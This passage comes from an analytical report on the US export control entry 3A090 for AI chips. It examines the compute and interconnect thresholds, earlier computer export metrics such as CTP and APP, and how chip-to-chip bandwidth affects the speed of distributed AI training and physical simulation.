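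Allen cited no official for this explanation and seems to have inferred it from the rule's wording and his knowledge of the chips. It agrees with Chhabra's earlier remark about combining large numbers of chips. It is therefore a well-informed interpretation, but it is not separate evidence of what BIS intended.

### What each threshold would have caught alone

If 3A090 had used only the compute threshold, it would have covered eight of the thirteen chips instead of five, adding the RTX 4090, the Hanguang 800 and the Bow. It would also have covered some workstation cards for designers and engineers, including Nvidia's RTX 6000 Ada, which uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090 and scores about 5,830.

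A rule about computing speed alone would have covered more of the consumer market over time. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in January 2023 that the thresholds might affect only a "sliver" of the commercial market for now, but that laptops, mobile phones and even cars could exceed them as technology improved. This was a reasonable worry about a fixed limit on computing speed, but it was less pressing while the interconnect threshold was in force. A laptop has little use for 600 gigabytes per second of traffic to other chips, so a laptop chip could have become many times faster and remained outside 3A090.

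The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to deal with this problem when it removed link speed from the test in 2023. It excluded chips that scored below 4800 if companies had not designed or marketed them for data centres. For faster consumer chips, which would include the RTX 4090, it created an exception that let exporters notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a licence. The interconnect threshold had made such provisions unnecessary by excluding these chips from the controls. BIS's later concern for consumer chips does not prove that sparing them was the threshold's purpose in 2022.

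Link speed also has an advantage over marketing as a way to separate chips, because buyers don't always use a chip as its maker intended. In a 2023 filing, NVIDIA told investors that people had bought its gaming chips to mine digital currencies, and warned that export controls could disrupt sales of its gaming products. A gaming chip can also do AI work, but its owner cannot add fast links that the manufacturer left out.

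By itself, the interconnect threshold would have caught the same five chips and probably the TPU v4, along with a lot of equipment that does little calculation. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a network switch chip announced in August 2022, moves 51.2 terabits per second, or 6,400 gigabytes per second, in each direction. Its total of 12,800 gigabytes per second is 21 times the threshold. The threshold would soon have caught ordinary server processors too. AMD's EPYC 9004 series, released in November 2022, has 128 PCIe lanes that each carry about 4 gigabytes per second each way, for a total of about 1,024 gigabytes per second.

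BIS said in 2023 that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. It explained that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer, so the computer control, 4A090, would not apply, though some such equipment could still come under a separate part of the list that covers encryption. This explanation relies on the type of product, not its speed, so it doesn't support the idea that BIS added the compute threshold to spare network switches. The threshold might also have been an unreliable safeguard for switches, because the 2022 definition of an operation included simple bit manipulation, which a switch does constantly.

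The rule would have made little sense as a control on AI chips without the compute threshold, because a fast link doesn't show that a chip can do AI calculations. Dropping the interconnect threshold would have left a workable rule that covered a few more chips, so the decision to exclude those chips needs explaining.

The same results could have come from a wish to keep China from building large training clusters, to protect sales of gaming and workstation chips, or simply to restrict the A100 and its equals. The Bow's omission fits the last motive best, because a policy aimed at every training cluster would have had reason to include it, and sales of a British chip did little for American companies. But one uncommon chip is weak evidence, since officials may not have considered it.

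The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar point about export controls in general. It told BIS that most entries for electronics and computers have such detailed technical parameters that nobody can infer the reason for a particular level from the entry alone. Comparing the entry with the chips on sale narrows the possibilities somewhat. For instance, it seems unlikely from this comparison that BIS needed the interconnect threshold to protect game consoles.

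### AI arithmetic and scientific arithmetic

BIS gave both AI and weapons simulation as reasons for the rule. Simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, so a chip's 64-bit score shows whether the compute threshold also measured its value for scientific work.

Three of the chips that met both thresholds have strong 64-bit hardware. The 64-bit rates in the table below are for matrix arithmetic (multiplying grids of numbers), which these chips do fastest.

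| Chip | Peak 64-bit rate (trillions per second) | Score at 64 bits | Score at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 19.5 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 4,288 | 15,824 |
| AMD MI250X | 95.7 | 6,125 | 6,128 |

The Nvidia chips would not have met the compute threshold on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific work. The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100 at 64 bits but still falls 11 per cent short of the threshold. At 16 bits, it reaches more than three times the threshold.

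The MI250X is different because AMD designed it with scientific computing in mind. It powers Frontier, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2022. Its scores at 16 and 64 bits are almost identical, and either one meets the threshold. For programs that cannot arrange their work as matrix multiplication, its 64-bit rate drops to 47.9 trillion operations per second and its score to 3,066, which is below the threshold. But BIS counted the higher figure, so the MI250X would have been controlled even if it had been unsuited to AI.

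A chip could therefore meet the compute threshold on its scientific arithmetic alone, but in practice the threshold selected among the thirteen by their speed at AI arithmetic. Only the MI250X reached 4800 at 64 bits, and it also reached it at 16 bits. Gaudi 2 and the BR100 met both thresholds although neither has hardware for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which makes them poor choices for many traditional simulations.

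As chips improved, they were increasingly likely to reach the fixed limit of 4800 through AI arithmetic before 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips had doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years, much more slowly than their 16-bit speed, and concluded that 64-bit hardware had become a lower priority for the company.

The separate supercomputer control suited simulation better, since BIS set its main limit at 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing. Reaching that limit would take about 1,050 MI250Xs or 1,500 H100s at their peak matrix rates, but about 77,500 RTX 4090s, because the gaming card performs only 1.29 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The RTX 4090's slow links kept it out of 3A090, but even with fast links it would have been a poor substitute for the controlled chips in simulation.

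## How earlier US computer export controls measured connections between processors

Long before 2022, US export controls depended partly on how fast processors could exchange data. Three older entries on connecting processors or computers were still in force when BIS wrote 3A090, and two of them set a data rate for the connections. The main measure of computer performance in the 1990s also gave some machines a lower score if their processors had slow links.

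### The older entries

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reprinted the three entries, all of which are in the lower, anti-terrorism tier of the control list. BIS did not explain their purposes there, so readers have to infer them from the wording.

Entry 3A991.a.3 covers a microprocessor with more than one bus or serial port that connects it directly to other microprocessors working in parallel, with a transfer rate of 2.5 megabytes per second. (A bus is a set of wires that carries data, and a megabyte is a thousandth of a gigabyte.) The wording suggests chips designed as building blocks for parallel computers, such as the T9000, a "transputer" with built-in links to other processors. SGS-Thomson's data sheet *IMS T9000* (1995) lists a peak rate of 10 megabytes per second for each link, four times the figure in the entry. Officials may have had transputers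 in mind, but this is only a guess.

Entry 4A994.c covers electronic assemblies, such as circuit boards, designed for combining 16 or more processors. It applies to assemblies shipped separately, so it seems meant to stop exporters from sending a parallel computer abroad in pieces. The entry once had a second test, which BIS had removed by 2022. An assembly met that test if all its channels to associated processors could together carry more than 40 million bytes per second. The interconnect threshold in 3A090 also adds up the speeds of all the relevant channels.

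Entry 4A994.j covers equipment for connecting computers at more than 80 megabytes per second. It excludes the wiring inside a computer, passive equipment and the controllers that attach a computer to an ordinary network. That leaves specialised hardware for making several computers work as one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), US rules applied to a foreign-made computer above a low speed limit if it contained even one of these American devices and was bound for Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.

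The 600 gigabytes per second threshold set in 3A090 in October 2022 is 7,500 times the earlier threshold for external connections and 240,000 times the earlier one for microprocessors.

A closer precedent comes from the 2001 control list, in the part of the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3* that dealt with chips controlled for national security reasons. Entry 3A001.a.3 covered a microprocessor that met any one of three conditions:

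1. It exceeded a set computing speed and had an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide.
2. Its maker used a compound semiconductor, a material other than plain silicon, and it ran at more than 40 megahertz.
3. It had more than one connection for use in a parallel processor, with a transfer rate above 2.5 megabytes per second.

Two decades before 3A090, the United States already tested individual chips for both computing speed and links to other chips. But a chip had to meet only one of the conditions to be covered, as with 3A991.p, the lower-tier entry that BIS added in 2022. The speed and link conditions later disappeared from 3A001.a.3, which has only the condition on compound semiconductors in an archived *Category 3* from about 2009.

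### Composite Theoretical Performance

For whole computers, the government used a single score called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula appears in *Category 4* of the Export Administration Regulations, also from the 2001 list. The formula's basic unit is the computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, and one chip can contain several.

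The exporter first worked out the speed of each element and adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled. The adjustment was

*L* = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96.

The earlier measure counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 16-bit operation as half. The compute score in 3A090 also gives longer numbers more weight, but in direct proportion to their length, so a 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

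The exporter then combined the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = *TP*₁ + *C*₂*TP*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*TP*ₙ

Here *TP* is the adjusted speed of an element and *C* is a discount. The fastest element counted in full. If the elements shared memory, each of the others generally counted at 75 per cent. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the discount depended on how many elements there were and how fast the channels were:

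*C*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ = the smaller of *S*ᵢ/20 and 1.

*S*ᵢ is the combined maximum data rate, in megabytes per second, of all the channels connected to that element. The base discount *b*ᵢ fell as the machine grew:

| Position of the element | Base discount |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| Above 256 | 0.30 |

Suppose a machine has four elements of 40 MTOPS each, with separate memories. If each has channels totalling 20 megabytes per second, the score is

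40 + 3 × 0.75 × 40 = 130 MTOPS.

If the channels total only 5 megabytes per second, *k* is 5/20, or 0.25, and the score is

40 + 3 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 40 = 62.5 MTOPS.

The slower channels cut the score by more than half, although the processors are the same. Channels faster than 20 megabytes per second would not raise the score above 130.

An exception weakened this effect for faster processors. The formula ignored channel speed for elements 2 to 12 if each was rated above 50 MTOPS. For a machine with sixteen elements of 100 MTOPS, reducing channel speed from 20 to 5 megabytes per second would lower the score by only 18 per cent, from 1,225 to 1,000.

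CTP resembles the joint test more than the old chip entries do because it took both computing speed and link speed into account. Under CTP, a fast processor with slow links could add little to a machine's score, but the discount was gradual, and slow links never removed a processor from the calculation altogether. By contrast, a chip with chip-to-chip bandwidth just below 600 gigabytes per second was outside 3A090 however fast it could calculate.

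The type of connection also mattered. Exporters had to add together processors if they were specially designed to be combined and they shared memory, or if specially designed hardware joined groups of processors and memory. They did not add together processors joined by local area networks (the ordinary networks within an office or building) or by connections that worked through software. Workstations on a local network therefore counted as separate computers, even if the owner ran them as a single system.

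### The 1990s debate over clusters

This treatment of ordinary networks meant that a buyer could get around the controls by importing workstations that were each below the limit and connecting them after delivery. The limit on whole machines would not have applied to the resulting large computer, because no exporter would have sold it.

Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott, who worked on information systems at the University of Arizona, studied how far governments could control such technology. They wrote an early study, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) in *High-Performance Computing*, with Russian specialists. These included the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and the council chairman of the Russian Transputer Association.

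The following year, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) concluded that governments could not effectively control exports of certain computer systems, and tried to define where control stopped being possible. According to GAO (1998), the study found important national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. It judged that control below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much and become increasingly ineffective, and that attempting it would damage the credibility of export controls and burden the computer industry. Georgia Tech's page on the study describes it as much of the basis for policy changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995.

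In a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked whether the three premises behind the controls still held: that important national security applications needed high-performance computers, that some countries of concern had the scientific and military means to pursue such applications, and that high-performance computers had features that made effective control possible.

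A government can monitor a small number of large, expensive supercomputers from a few manufacturers much more easily than a mass market in workstations. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. If officials could not restrict the individual machines, the specialised hardware for connecting them was one of the few parts of a cluster they could still control. This is a plausible reason for entries such as 4A994.j, and it may explain why those entries left out ordinary network equipment.

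### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006, BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) as the measure for computers, though it kept CTP for some chip entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on APP the previous December.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the composite theoretical performance (CTP) metric had not kept up with changes in computer design and the growth of clusters built from ordinary parts. It did not distinguish those clusters from specialised vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which BIS considered more important to national security. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap microprocessors had become good at for multimedia, so it could overstate these processors' value for scientific work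 by as much as a factor of two.

APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Four ordinary processors that each perform 10 billion such operations per second score

4 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.012,

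whether their links carry 5 megabytes per second or 500. The term for link speed had gone. BIS chose the weight of 0.3 because ordinary systems performed roughly a third as well as vector systems across a range of applications. A fixed discount for the type of processor thus replaced one that depended partly on the machine's connections.

By then, the old term probably already did little to distinguish one system from another, because it treated all channels above 20 megabytes per second alike. A one-gigabit link, common by 2006, carries 125 megabytes per second.

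Since 1999, BIS had received proposals to include memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both in the formula. It said all the alternatives "raised definitional problems or required even more vendor-proprietary data" than CTP did. But the controls continued to take connections into account. Exporters still left out processors joined by ordinary networks when they calculated APP, and BIS kept separate entries for fast connecting equipment, including 4A003.g, which covered external connections above 1.25 gigabytes per second.

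The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. BIS said this level took account of computing power already available abroad, as shown by Chinese clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers. BIS still aimed to control vector machines and "proprietary cluster systems", so in practice it accepted that it could not control many ordinary clusters and concentrated on those built from special technology. NVLink was also proprietary, and few chips in 2022 had links as fast, so a threshold based on its speed could similarly separate special hardware from ordinary hardware, though BIS did not give this as its reason.

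The 2006 objection about confidential data was a weak argument against 3A090, because exporters could find a chip's link speed in the manufacturer's brochure. Definition was still a problem, and one commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to define "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" and explain how to calculate it.

### Rating a computer and rating a chip

The older formulas mostly rated complete computers, while 3A090 rated one chip. In 2023, a commenter noted that entry 4A003.b already controlled computers based on their APP, with a limit that had risen to 29, and asked which limit applied to exports to China. BIS replied that 3A090 and 4A090, the related entry for computers, depend on the performance of a single chip, while APP "describes aggregate performance across multiple chips". A computer could exceed both limits.

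Both the 2001 list and the 2022 rule rated individual chips as well as whole systems. The 2001 list used composite theoretical performance (CTP) to rate both microprocessors and computers, and the 2022 rule rated whole systems in its separate supercomputer control.

Link speed plays a different role when the product is a single chip. The exporter of a finished computer knows how its processors are connected, so CTP could use the actual channels to estimate what each processor added. The exporter of a loose chip may not know what the buyer will build, so the chip's maximum link speed serves as an estimate of how much it could contribute to a future machine.

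Rating the chip also helps with the cluster problem of the 1990s. US officials cannot easily license a cluster that a Chinese company assembles in China, but they can license the chips that go into it. This works only if buyers can't easily get equivalent chips elsewhere, as they could with ordinary workstations. On this reasoning, the interconnect threshold applied an old concern about combined processors to individual chips. In its reply, BIS explained how the measures differed but did not say why the rule tested links.

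### Whether the 2022 drafters used these precedents

The drafters of 3A090 had certainly seen some of the older text, because they added new paragraphs to 3A991 and 4A994, the entries that contain the three old tests. Those tests appear in the 2022 rule only because of these additions.

The wording of 3A090 suggests that its drafters also borrowed from the computer formulas. The phrases "maximum value theoretically possible" and "in a manual or brochure" appear both in its notes on computing speed and in the notes on CTP and APP. The CTP formula also used the largest word length when an operation involved several, much as 3A090 uses the highest bit length. These similarities are too specific to be a coincidence, but they mostly concern how to count computing speed and do not show where the interconnect threshold came from.

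In response to the complaint that 4A090 was too broad, BIS said that the entry's structure was "not new to Category 4", the computer section of the list, since exporters already had to work out the APP of a computer's processor to classify some computers. BIS made no such comparison for the joint test of speed and bandwidth.

The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee helped to prepare a guide to APP, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. In 2023, BIS said it had considered preparing a similar guide to 3A090 with the same committee before deciding to simplify the entry instead. Members may have remembered the earlier debate about interconnect bandwidth, but committees change over sixteen years, and BIS has not published their advice on the 2022 thresholds.

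The precedents make it more likely that officials saw link speed as a sign of how well chips would work together, because that was its role in CTP. They are much weaker evidence about the decision to require both thresholds, because the old chip entry used "or" rather than "and", and the most recent computer formula had dropped link speed. Showing that the drafters took the joint test from earlier controls would require a drafting memo, a record of discussions between departments, or an account from someone who worked on the text.

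## Why parallel computing theory links fast connections to training and simulation

The older American formula for rating computers gave a processor less credit if its channels to other processors were slow. Parallel computing theory explains why slow channels matter. They leave a chip waiting for results from other chips, and how long it waits depends on how engineers divide the work.

The usual methods of training a large language model involve some data exchanges that a slow network handles easily and others that need something like NVLink. A regulator therefore has good reason to treat an A100 differently from a gaming card, but much less reason to treat links of 600 gigabytes per second differently from links of 400.

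### Why developers split a model across chips

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. Each layer recalculates these lists and passes them to the next. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the length of each list is the model's width.

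GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, while the largest A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs more memory because the chips must also store activations and the data they use to adjust the parameters. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 4 to 10 times the size of the model alone. By that estimate, a developer would need 18 to 44 A100s just to hold GPT-3 during training.

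Time is the other constraint. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that a single V100, the A100's predecessor, would take about 288 years to train GPT-3, even if the model fitted in its memory.

### Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which examples go through the layers in order and produce an output. A backward pass then goes from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every parameter. The gradient shows which way to adjust the parameter, and by how much, to reduce the error. Developers have three main ways to divide this work among chips and usually combine them.

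In **data parallelism**, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The chips combine their gradients before they adjust the parameters, so the copies stay identical. Each parameter has one gradient, so the exchange is as large as the model, but it happens only once per step.

Avesani and colleagues give the example of training a small model, with 128 million parameters, on eight Nvidia L40S chips. At the speed they measured, each chip calculates for about 0.6 seconds before it shares 256 megabytes of gradients. With an efficient method, each chip sends 448 megabytes, which takes about 14 milliseconds over a PCIe connection carrying 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. The exchange adds about 2 per cent to the step. Anyone whose model fits on one chip can train it on several without NVLink.

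**Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a set of consecutive layers. A chip sends its activations to the chip that holds the next layers, and later receives gradients back. Data moves between chips only where one set of layers ends and the next begins, so a fairly slow link is often enough.

The main drawback is idle time, because later stages must wait for the first examples to reach them. Developers reduce this by feeding in many small batches, one after another. For a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* small batches, Narayanan and colleagues calculate that idle time equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the time spent on useful work. With 8 stages and 64 batches, that is 7/64, or about 11 per cent.

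**Tensor parallelism** divides the calculations inside each layer among chips. A layer multiplies its activations by large grids of parameters, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the parameters, each can calculate only part of every sum. The chips must add their partial sums before the next part of the model can use the totals. With the method that Narayanan and colleagues used, this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 384 times for GPT-3's 96 layers.

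Chips can't easily do other work during these exchanges, because the next calculation needs the result. In data parallelism, chips can send some gradients while still calculating others, according to *ATP* (2023), a paper on tensor parallelism. The exchanges also happen much more often. When Avesani and colleagues split their small model's layers across eight chips, they estimated one exchange every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass. To keep up, each chip would have to send about 59 gigabytes per second, nearly twice what the PCIe connection carries in one direction.

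### The cost of an all-reduce

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an operation called all-reduce. Each chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the entry-by-entry sum of all the lists.

The simplest method is for every chip to send its whole list to every other chip. With eight chips, each one sends seven copies. A ring needs much less traffic:

1. Each of the eight chips divides its list into eight equal pieces.
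2. In every round, each chip passes one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own numbers to it.
3. After seven rounds, each chip holds the finished total for one piece.
4. The chips pass the finished pieces around the ring for seven more rounds, until every chip has all eight.

Each chip has then sent 14 pieces, each an eighth of the list, or 1.75 times the whole list. For *N* chips and a list of *D* bytes, the general formulas are

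data sent per chip = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *D*

time = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *D*/*W*

where *W* is the bandwidth in one direction. A chip can send and receive at once, so the formula uses only half of a figure that adds both directions together. For links that just met the 600 threshold, *W* is 300 gigabytes per second. *SignMuon* (2026), a paper on training across several machines, also counts one direction in its cost formula.

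In a ring of *N* chips, each chip sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the data being summed. This multiplier approaches 2 as *N* grows, so adding chips to a large ring hardly changes how much each one sends. No method in which the chips do all the summing can guarantee every chip a smaller load. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that at least one chip must send that much.

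Developers can get around this limit by having another processor do the adding. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this in a cluster where PCIe bandwidth limited the usual ring method. Its software copies gradients into the server's main memory, where an ordinary processor adds them. Each GPU sends its data once and receives the result once, so it uses roughly half as much PCIe bandwidth as it would in a large ring. Better software can therefore partly compensate for limited bandwidth between chips.

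Each round also has a startup delay, which faster links don't shorten. If the delay is *a* seconds, the ring takes an extra 2(*N* − 1) × *a* seconds. This is a small share of the total time for large transfers but can be most of it for small ones. Avesani and colleagues describe an alternative that passes data up and down a tree of chips, which takes fewer rounds, so it suits short messages better.

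### How much slower links would cost

Consider one layer of a GPT-3-sized model on eight A100s in a single server, using tensor parallelism. The chips process one sequence of 2,048 tokens, with 16-bit activations. The list for each all-reduce takes up

2,048 × 12,288 × 2 bytes = 50.3 megabytes.

Each chip sends 1.75 times that amount, or 88 megabytes. Over the four all-reduces in the forward and backward passes, each chip sends 352 megabytes. Narayanan and colleagues' formula for tensor-parallel traffic gives the same figure.

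The arithmetic comes to about 72 × 2,048 × 12,288² operations, plus 3 per cent for comparing tokens with one another within the layer. The total is 22.9 trillion operations, which works out to 2.86 trillion per chip. An A100 running at half its peak of 312 trillion operations per second would need 18.3 milliseconds to do its share. Half is a reasonable assumption, since Narayanan and colleagues reached 44 to 52 per cent of peak in full training steps.

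| Link speed, both directions (gigabytes per second) | One direction | Exchange time (milliseconds) | Exchange plus arithmetic (milliseconds) | Extra time compared with 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 1.2 | 19.5 | – |
| 400 | 200 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 3% |
| 64 | 32 | 11.0 | 29.3 | 50% |

Using PCIe alone would make the layer take 50 per cent longer. Cutting link bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second would make it only 3 per cent slower, because the exchange was already a small part of the total time. On these assumptions, a manufacturer would have to reduce the links to about 225 gigabytes per second to make the layer 10 per cent slower.

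The estimate leaves out several things:

- **Startup delays.** Four all-reduces take 56 rounds. If each round had a delay of 5 microseconds, they would add 0.28 milliseconds at any link speed.
- **Imperfect links.** Real links don't deliver their full advertised speed to the program. Avesani and colleagues put the overhead of PCIe at roughly 5 to 10 per cent for large transfers, and the GPUs may also have to share its paths with storage and network cards. The result for 64 gigabytes per second is therefore probably too favourable.
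- **Recalculation.** Developers often save memory by discarding activations and calculating them again during the backward pass. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) therefore counts six all-reduces per layer instead of four. The arithmetic also grows by a third, so the cost of a cut to 400 rises only slightly, to 3.4 per cent.
- **Overlap.** The calculation assumes that chips never compute while they exchange data. Any overlap would make slower links less costly.

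The result also depends on the model and the chip. As layers get wider, arithmetic grows with the square of the width but traffic grows only in proportion to it, so models with narrow layers depend more on fast links. With a width of 4,096, the exchange at 600 gigabytes per second would take about 18 per cent as long as the arithmetic, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-3.

Faster chips also depend more on their links. Running at half its peak speed, an H100 would finish the same arithmetic in 5.8 milliseconds, and reducing its NVLink from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 would make the layer about 15 per cent slower. A fixed limit on link speed therefore becomes more restrictive as computing speeds rise, which is one argument for leaving computing speed uncontrolled in chips with slow links. The argument is weak at a limit of 600 gigabytes per second, because a chip ten times as fast as the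 A100, with links just under that limit, would still finish the layer about 6.5 times as quickly.

Running a trained model can also require fast links. A model too large for one chip still needs two all-reduces per layer in its forward pass. *Ladder-residual* (2025) reports that these can account for 38 per cent of the response time for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, even with NVLink. The share can be much higher than in the training example because a chip generating text may process only a few tokens at a time, so it does little arithmetic between exchanges.

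### Links inside a server and the network between servers

The example used eight chips because large AI servers usually had eight. *Ladder-residual* attributes this limit to the number of available PCIe connections and the difficulty of powering and cooling more chips in one machine. Clusters with thousands of chips also need a network between servers.

Each server that Narayanan and colleagues used had eight A100s and eight network cards for communication between servers. Each card carried 25 gigabytes per second in each direction, a twelfth of the NVLink speed of one A100.

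Because of this difference, developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server and use pipeline and data parallelism between servers. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) treats tensor parallelism as practical only over fast links inside a server, such as NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric.

One of the arrangements that Narayanan and colleagues tested shows how the traffic divides. They ran a GPT-3-sized model on 1,536 A100s, with each copy spread over 96 chips. If each server used tensor parallelism among its eight chips, a copy had 12 pipeline stages of eight layers each, and there were 16 copies. Each copy processed 96 sequences per step. With 16-bit values and the simplest pipeline schedule, the formulas give the following traffic:

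| Form of parallelism | What a chip sends | Amount per step (gigabytes) | Link | Time at full link speed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial sums within layers | 271 | NVLink | 0.9 |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients between stages | 1.2 | Network | 0.05 |
| Data | Gradients for its share of the parameters | 6.8 | Network | 0.3 |

The arithmetic takes about 14 seconds per step. NVLink carries 97 per cent of the data each chip sends, even though the training run uses 192 servers. If the eight chips that share each layer were in eight different servers, exchanging data would take them about 11 seconds per step instead of 0.9.

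The pipeline traffic is so small partly because Narayanan and colleagues avoided sending duplicate data between servers. All eight chips in a server hold the same activations at the end of a layer, so each can send a different eighth to the next server through its own network card. The receiving chips then share the pieces over NVLink to rebuild the full set, so the fast links inside each server reduce the load on the network between servers.

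The interconnect threshold mostly measured the links inside a server. A network card that carries 25 gigabytes per second each way would contribute only 50 of the 600 gigabytes per second. Buyers also purchase network cards separately and can attach them to chips that have only PCIe. The A100's PCIe connection carries 32 gigabytes per second each way, which is enough for one of these cards if nothing else is using the connection.

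A gaming card with the same PCIe speed could therefore, in principle, exchange data between servers about as fast as an A100. But it would be at a disadvantage inside the server, where tensor parallelism needs much faster links. The threshold did not limit the number of servers a buyer could connect or the speed of the network between them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed nearly the reverse. They wanted a way to confirm that a country was not using known chips for a large training run, while still letting it run finished language models. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast links within the group but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could receive questions and send answers, which are small, but could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups.

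This would limit the size of a training run more directly than 3A090 did, because it restricts the connections between groups. Inspectors would also need physical access to the data centre, whereas an export control officer generally has to decide before the buyer builds anything.

### Communication in physical simulation

US officials were concerned about simulation as well as AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) mentions the "data volumes and computational loads" needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It mentions them when explaining limits on American help for Chinese chip factories, and does not discuss how processors in such simulations communicate.

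A simulation of an explosion, or of the air around a missile, commonly divides space into small cells and calculates how they change over many short time steps. Pressure and heat spread between neighbouring cells, so each cell depends on those next to it. Engineers give each chip a block of neighbouring cells. At every step, chips with adjoining blocks exchange the values along their shared boundaries.

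Suppose a chip holds a cube with 512 cells on each side, or 134 million cells, and stores five 64-bit numbers for each. The six faces contain about 1.6 million cells, so the chip sends 63 megabytes per step. Sending that data takes 0.2 milliseconds at 300 gigabytes per second and 2 milliseconds at 32.

NVIDIA lists the A100's ordinary 64-bit peak as 9.7 trillion operations per second. At half that rate, a step would take about 28 milliseconds if each cell needs 1,000 operations. Exchanging boundary data would take little time by comparison, even over PCIe. The exchange matters more when engineers divide the same problem among more chips, because a smaller cube has more surface for its volume. Halving each side cuts the arithmetic per chip to an eighth but the boundary data only to a quarter.

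Other steps involve the whole simulated region. Some methods use a Fourier transform, which describes a quantity such as pressure as a sum of waves extending across the region. Calculating each wave requires data from every cell, so each chip commonly has to send a different part of its data to every other chip, an all-to-all exchange.

With eight chips and the same cubes, each chip would send 0.94 gigabytes to transform one quantity. Sending that would take 3 milliseconds at 300 gigabytes per second. At 32 gigabytes per second it would take 29 milliseconds, which is longer than the arithmetic for the whole step would take. Simulations that rely on such exchanges and run within one server therefore benefit greatly from fast links.

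A machine at the rule's supercomputer threshold would be much larger, with about 5,100 A100s in roughly 640 servers. In an all-to-all exchange, only seven of each chip's roughly 5,100 partners would be in the same server, so more than 99 per cent of the data would have to cross the network. For simulations of this kind, network speed matters far more than NVLink speed.

Many simulations also combine values from all the chips into a single shared number, such as the longest time step safe for every cell. The messages are tiny, so the delay in starting each transfer matters more than bandwidth. The interconnect threshold did not cover that delay.

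The case for fast links is therefore less direct for weapons simulation than for training large AI models. How much communication a simulation needs depends on the method, and the largest runs depend heavily on equipment that 3A090 did not test.

### Whether fast links are a good sign of a cluster

Link speed may be a poor way for a regulator to identify chips that will end up in clusters, even if large clusters benefit from fast links. A test based on it can miss chips that work well in clusters with slower links and include chips that are never used in one.

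The 2022 threshold tended to exempt useful chips. A chip with links of 400 gigabytes per second would lose little performance in the GPT-3 example, yet 3A090 did not cover it. Graphcore built its Bow chip for large training systems even though its links were slower still. DeepSeek's cluster shows that developers can adapt their software to chips that communicate over PCIe. Slow links make large-scale training less efficient and harder to program, but still possible.

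The threshold could also cover a chip in a small group, because it depends on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, not on how many it is connected to. An A100 bridged to one other plug-in card has the same link speed as one in a cluster of thousands.

Fast links take up space on a chip and use power, and they are of little use to someone who runs the chip alone. A manufacturer that adds links totalling 600 gigabytes per second probably expects its customers to have several chips working closely together on one problem. In 2022, that usually meant AI or scientific computing in a data centre.

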